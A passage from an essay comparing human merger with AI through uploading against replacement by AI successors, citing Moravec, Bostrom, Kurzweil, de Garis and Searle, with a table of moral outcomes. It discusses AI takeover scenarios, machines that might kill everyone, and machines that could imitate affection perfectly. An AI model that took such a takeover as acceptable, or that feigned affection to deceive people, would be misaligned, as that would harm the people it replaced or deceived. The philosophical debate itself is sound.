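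The obvious objection to judging an outcome only by the world it produces is that this seems to permit killing everyone to make room for slightly happier beings. Defenders of this view can usually reply that mass killing causes terror and grief, and that no one could trust the killers to create anything good. But Moravec expected the robots' takeover to be swift and painless. If he were right, and the successors really were happier, these replies would mostly fail. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the view, or at least to add that killing someone wrongs her whatever happens afterwards.

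Counting only particular people also has an awkward consequence. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom considered the idea that a good posthuman future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. If so, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would die before it without a breakthrough in life extension or the freezing of brains. He left the problem unresolved, and it is a serious one for the forecasts of 1999. A reader who was forty that year would have to live to 140 to see Kurzweil's 2099. If she died before uploading was possible, both merger and replacement would happen only to other people. She may still care which of them happens to her grandchildren, but on a strict version of the view it is hard to explain why anyone should care about people not yet born.

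The same question still causes arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligent AI, have written that humanity should not "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak". Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* objects that they count technologically modified descendants as human, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without what they would call human extinction. Whether or not that objection is fair, their wording leaves open what they would think of a replacement that wasn't bleak.

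### The people who stay human

Hugo de Garis, an artificial-intelligence researcher, thought that people who stayed human would see little difference between merger and replacement. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a conflict between Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines, and Terrans, who want to stop them. He doubted that people could avoid taking sides by becoming cyborgs, because he expected a tiny amount of advanced computing material to outperform the whole brain by an enormous factor. Anyone who added it to her head would be a godlike machine in a human body, and the Terrans would fear her as much as any other. He imagined a mother who has her baby enhanced and finds she has lost the child she would have known.

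Kurzweil's figures for 2099 support de Garis on ability. If a person's neurons do one part in 10²⁷ of her thinking, a neighbour without implants cannot predict her much better than he could predict a robot. She is harder to deal with in one way, because he can recognise a robot but may not be able to tell that she has implants.

Alien abilities do not require alien motives, though. The enhanced child might still love her mother and want to protect her, while a robot that merely outbid humans for land would have no such attachment. Her mother would have trouble telling the two apart, since a sufficiently intelligent machine could imitate affection perfectly, but that would not make them equally dangerous. De Garis's argument also concerns only the Terrans' safety. A Terran whose brother became a cyborg might fear him and still be glad he was alive, unless she agreed with Schneider that the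 enhancements had killed him.

### When the difference is large, small or nil

| If this is true | The moral difference is |
|---|---|
| Uploading preserves people, most can get it, and those who stay biological would otherwise die | Large: billions of people live who would have died |
| Uploading preserves people, but only a few get it | Large for those few and small for everyone else |
| Uploading preserves nobody, and the machines would kill everyone anyway | Nil, if only particular people count |
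| Uploading preserves nobody, and the machines would leave people alone | Large, and in favour of replacement |
| Only the value of the world counts, and the successors are equally good | Nil |
| Only the value of the world counts, and one kind of successor is kinder or happier | As large as the gap between them, in either direction |
| Only the safety of people who stay human counts | Small, unless the merged keep some loyalty to them |

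If Searle was right about consciousness, neither uploads nor robots that merely run programs would have experiences. Bostrom thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind ran on neurons or on silicon, but he considered a world without conscious beings worthless, however advanced. By that standard, if Searle was right, a world of only uploads would be as worthless as one of only robots. Merger would be better than replacement only if some people kept enough of their brains to stay conscious.

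Someone who cannot decide between these premises might still prefer merger if it were sometimes much better than replacement and never worse, but it can be worse. Two billion people might upload and die when the machines would have let them live, or the first successful upload might keep the technology for itself. Gradual uploading, wide access and a decent life for people who refuse would all reduce these risks, but they take time, and the defensive case for merging depends on there being very little.
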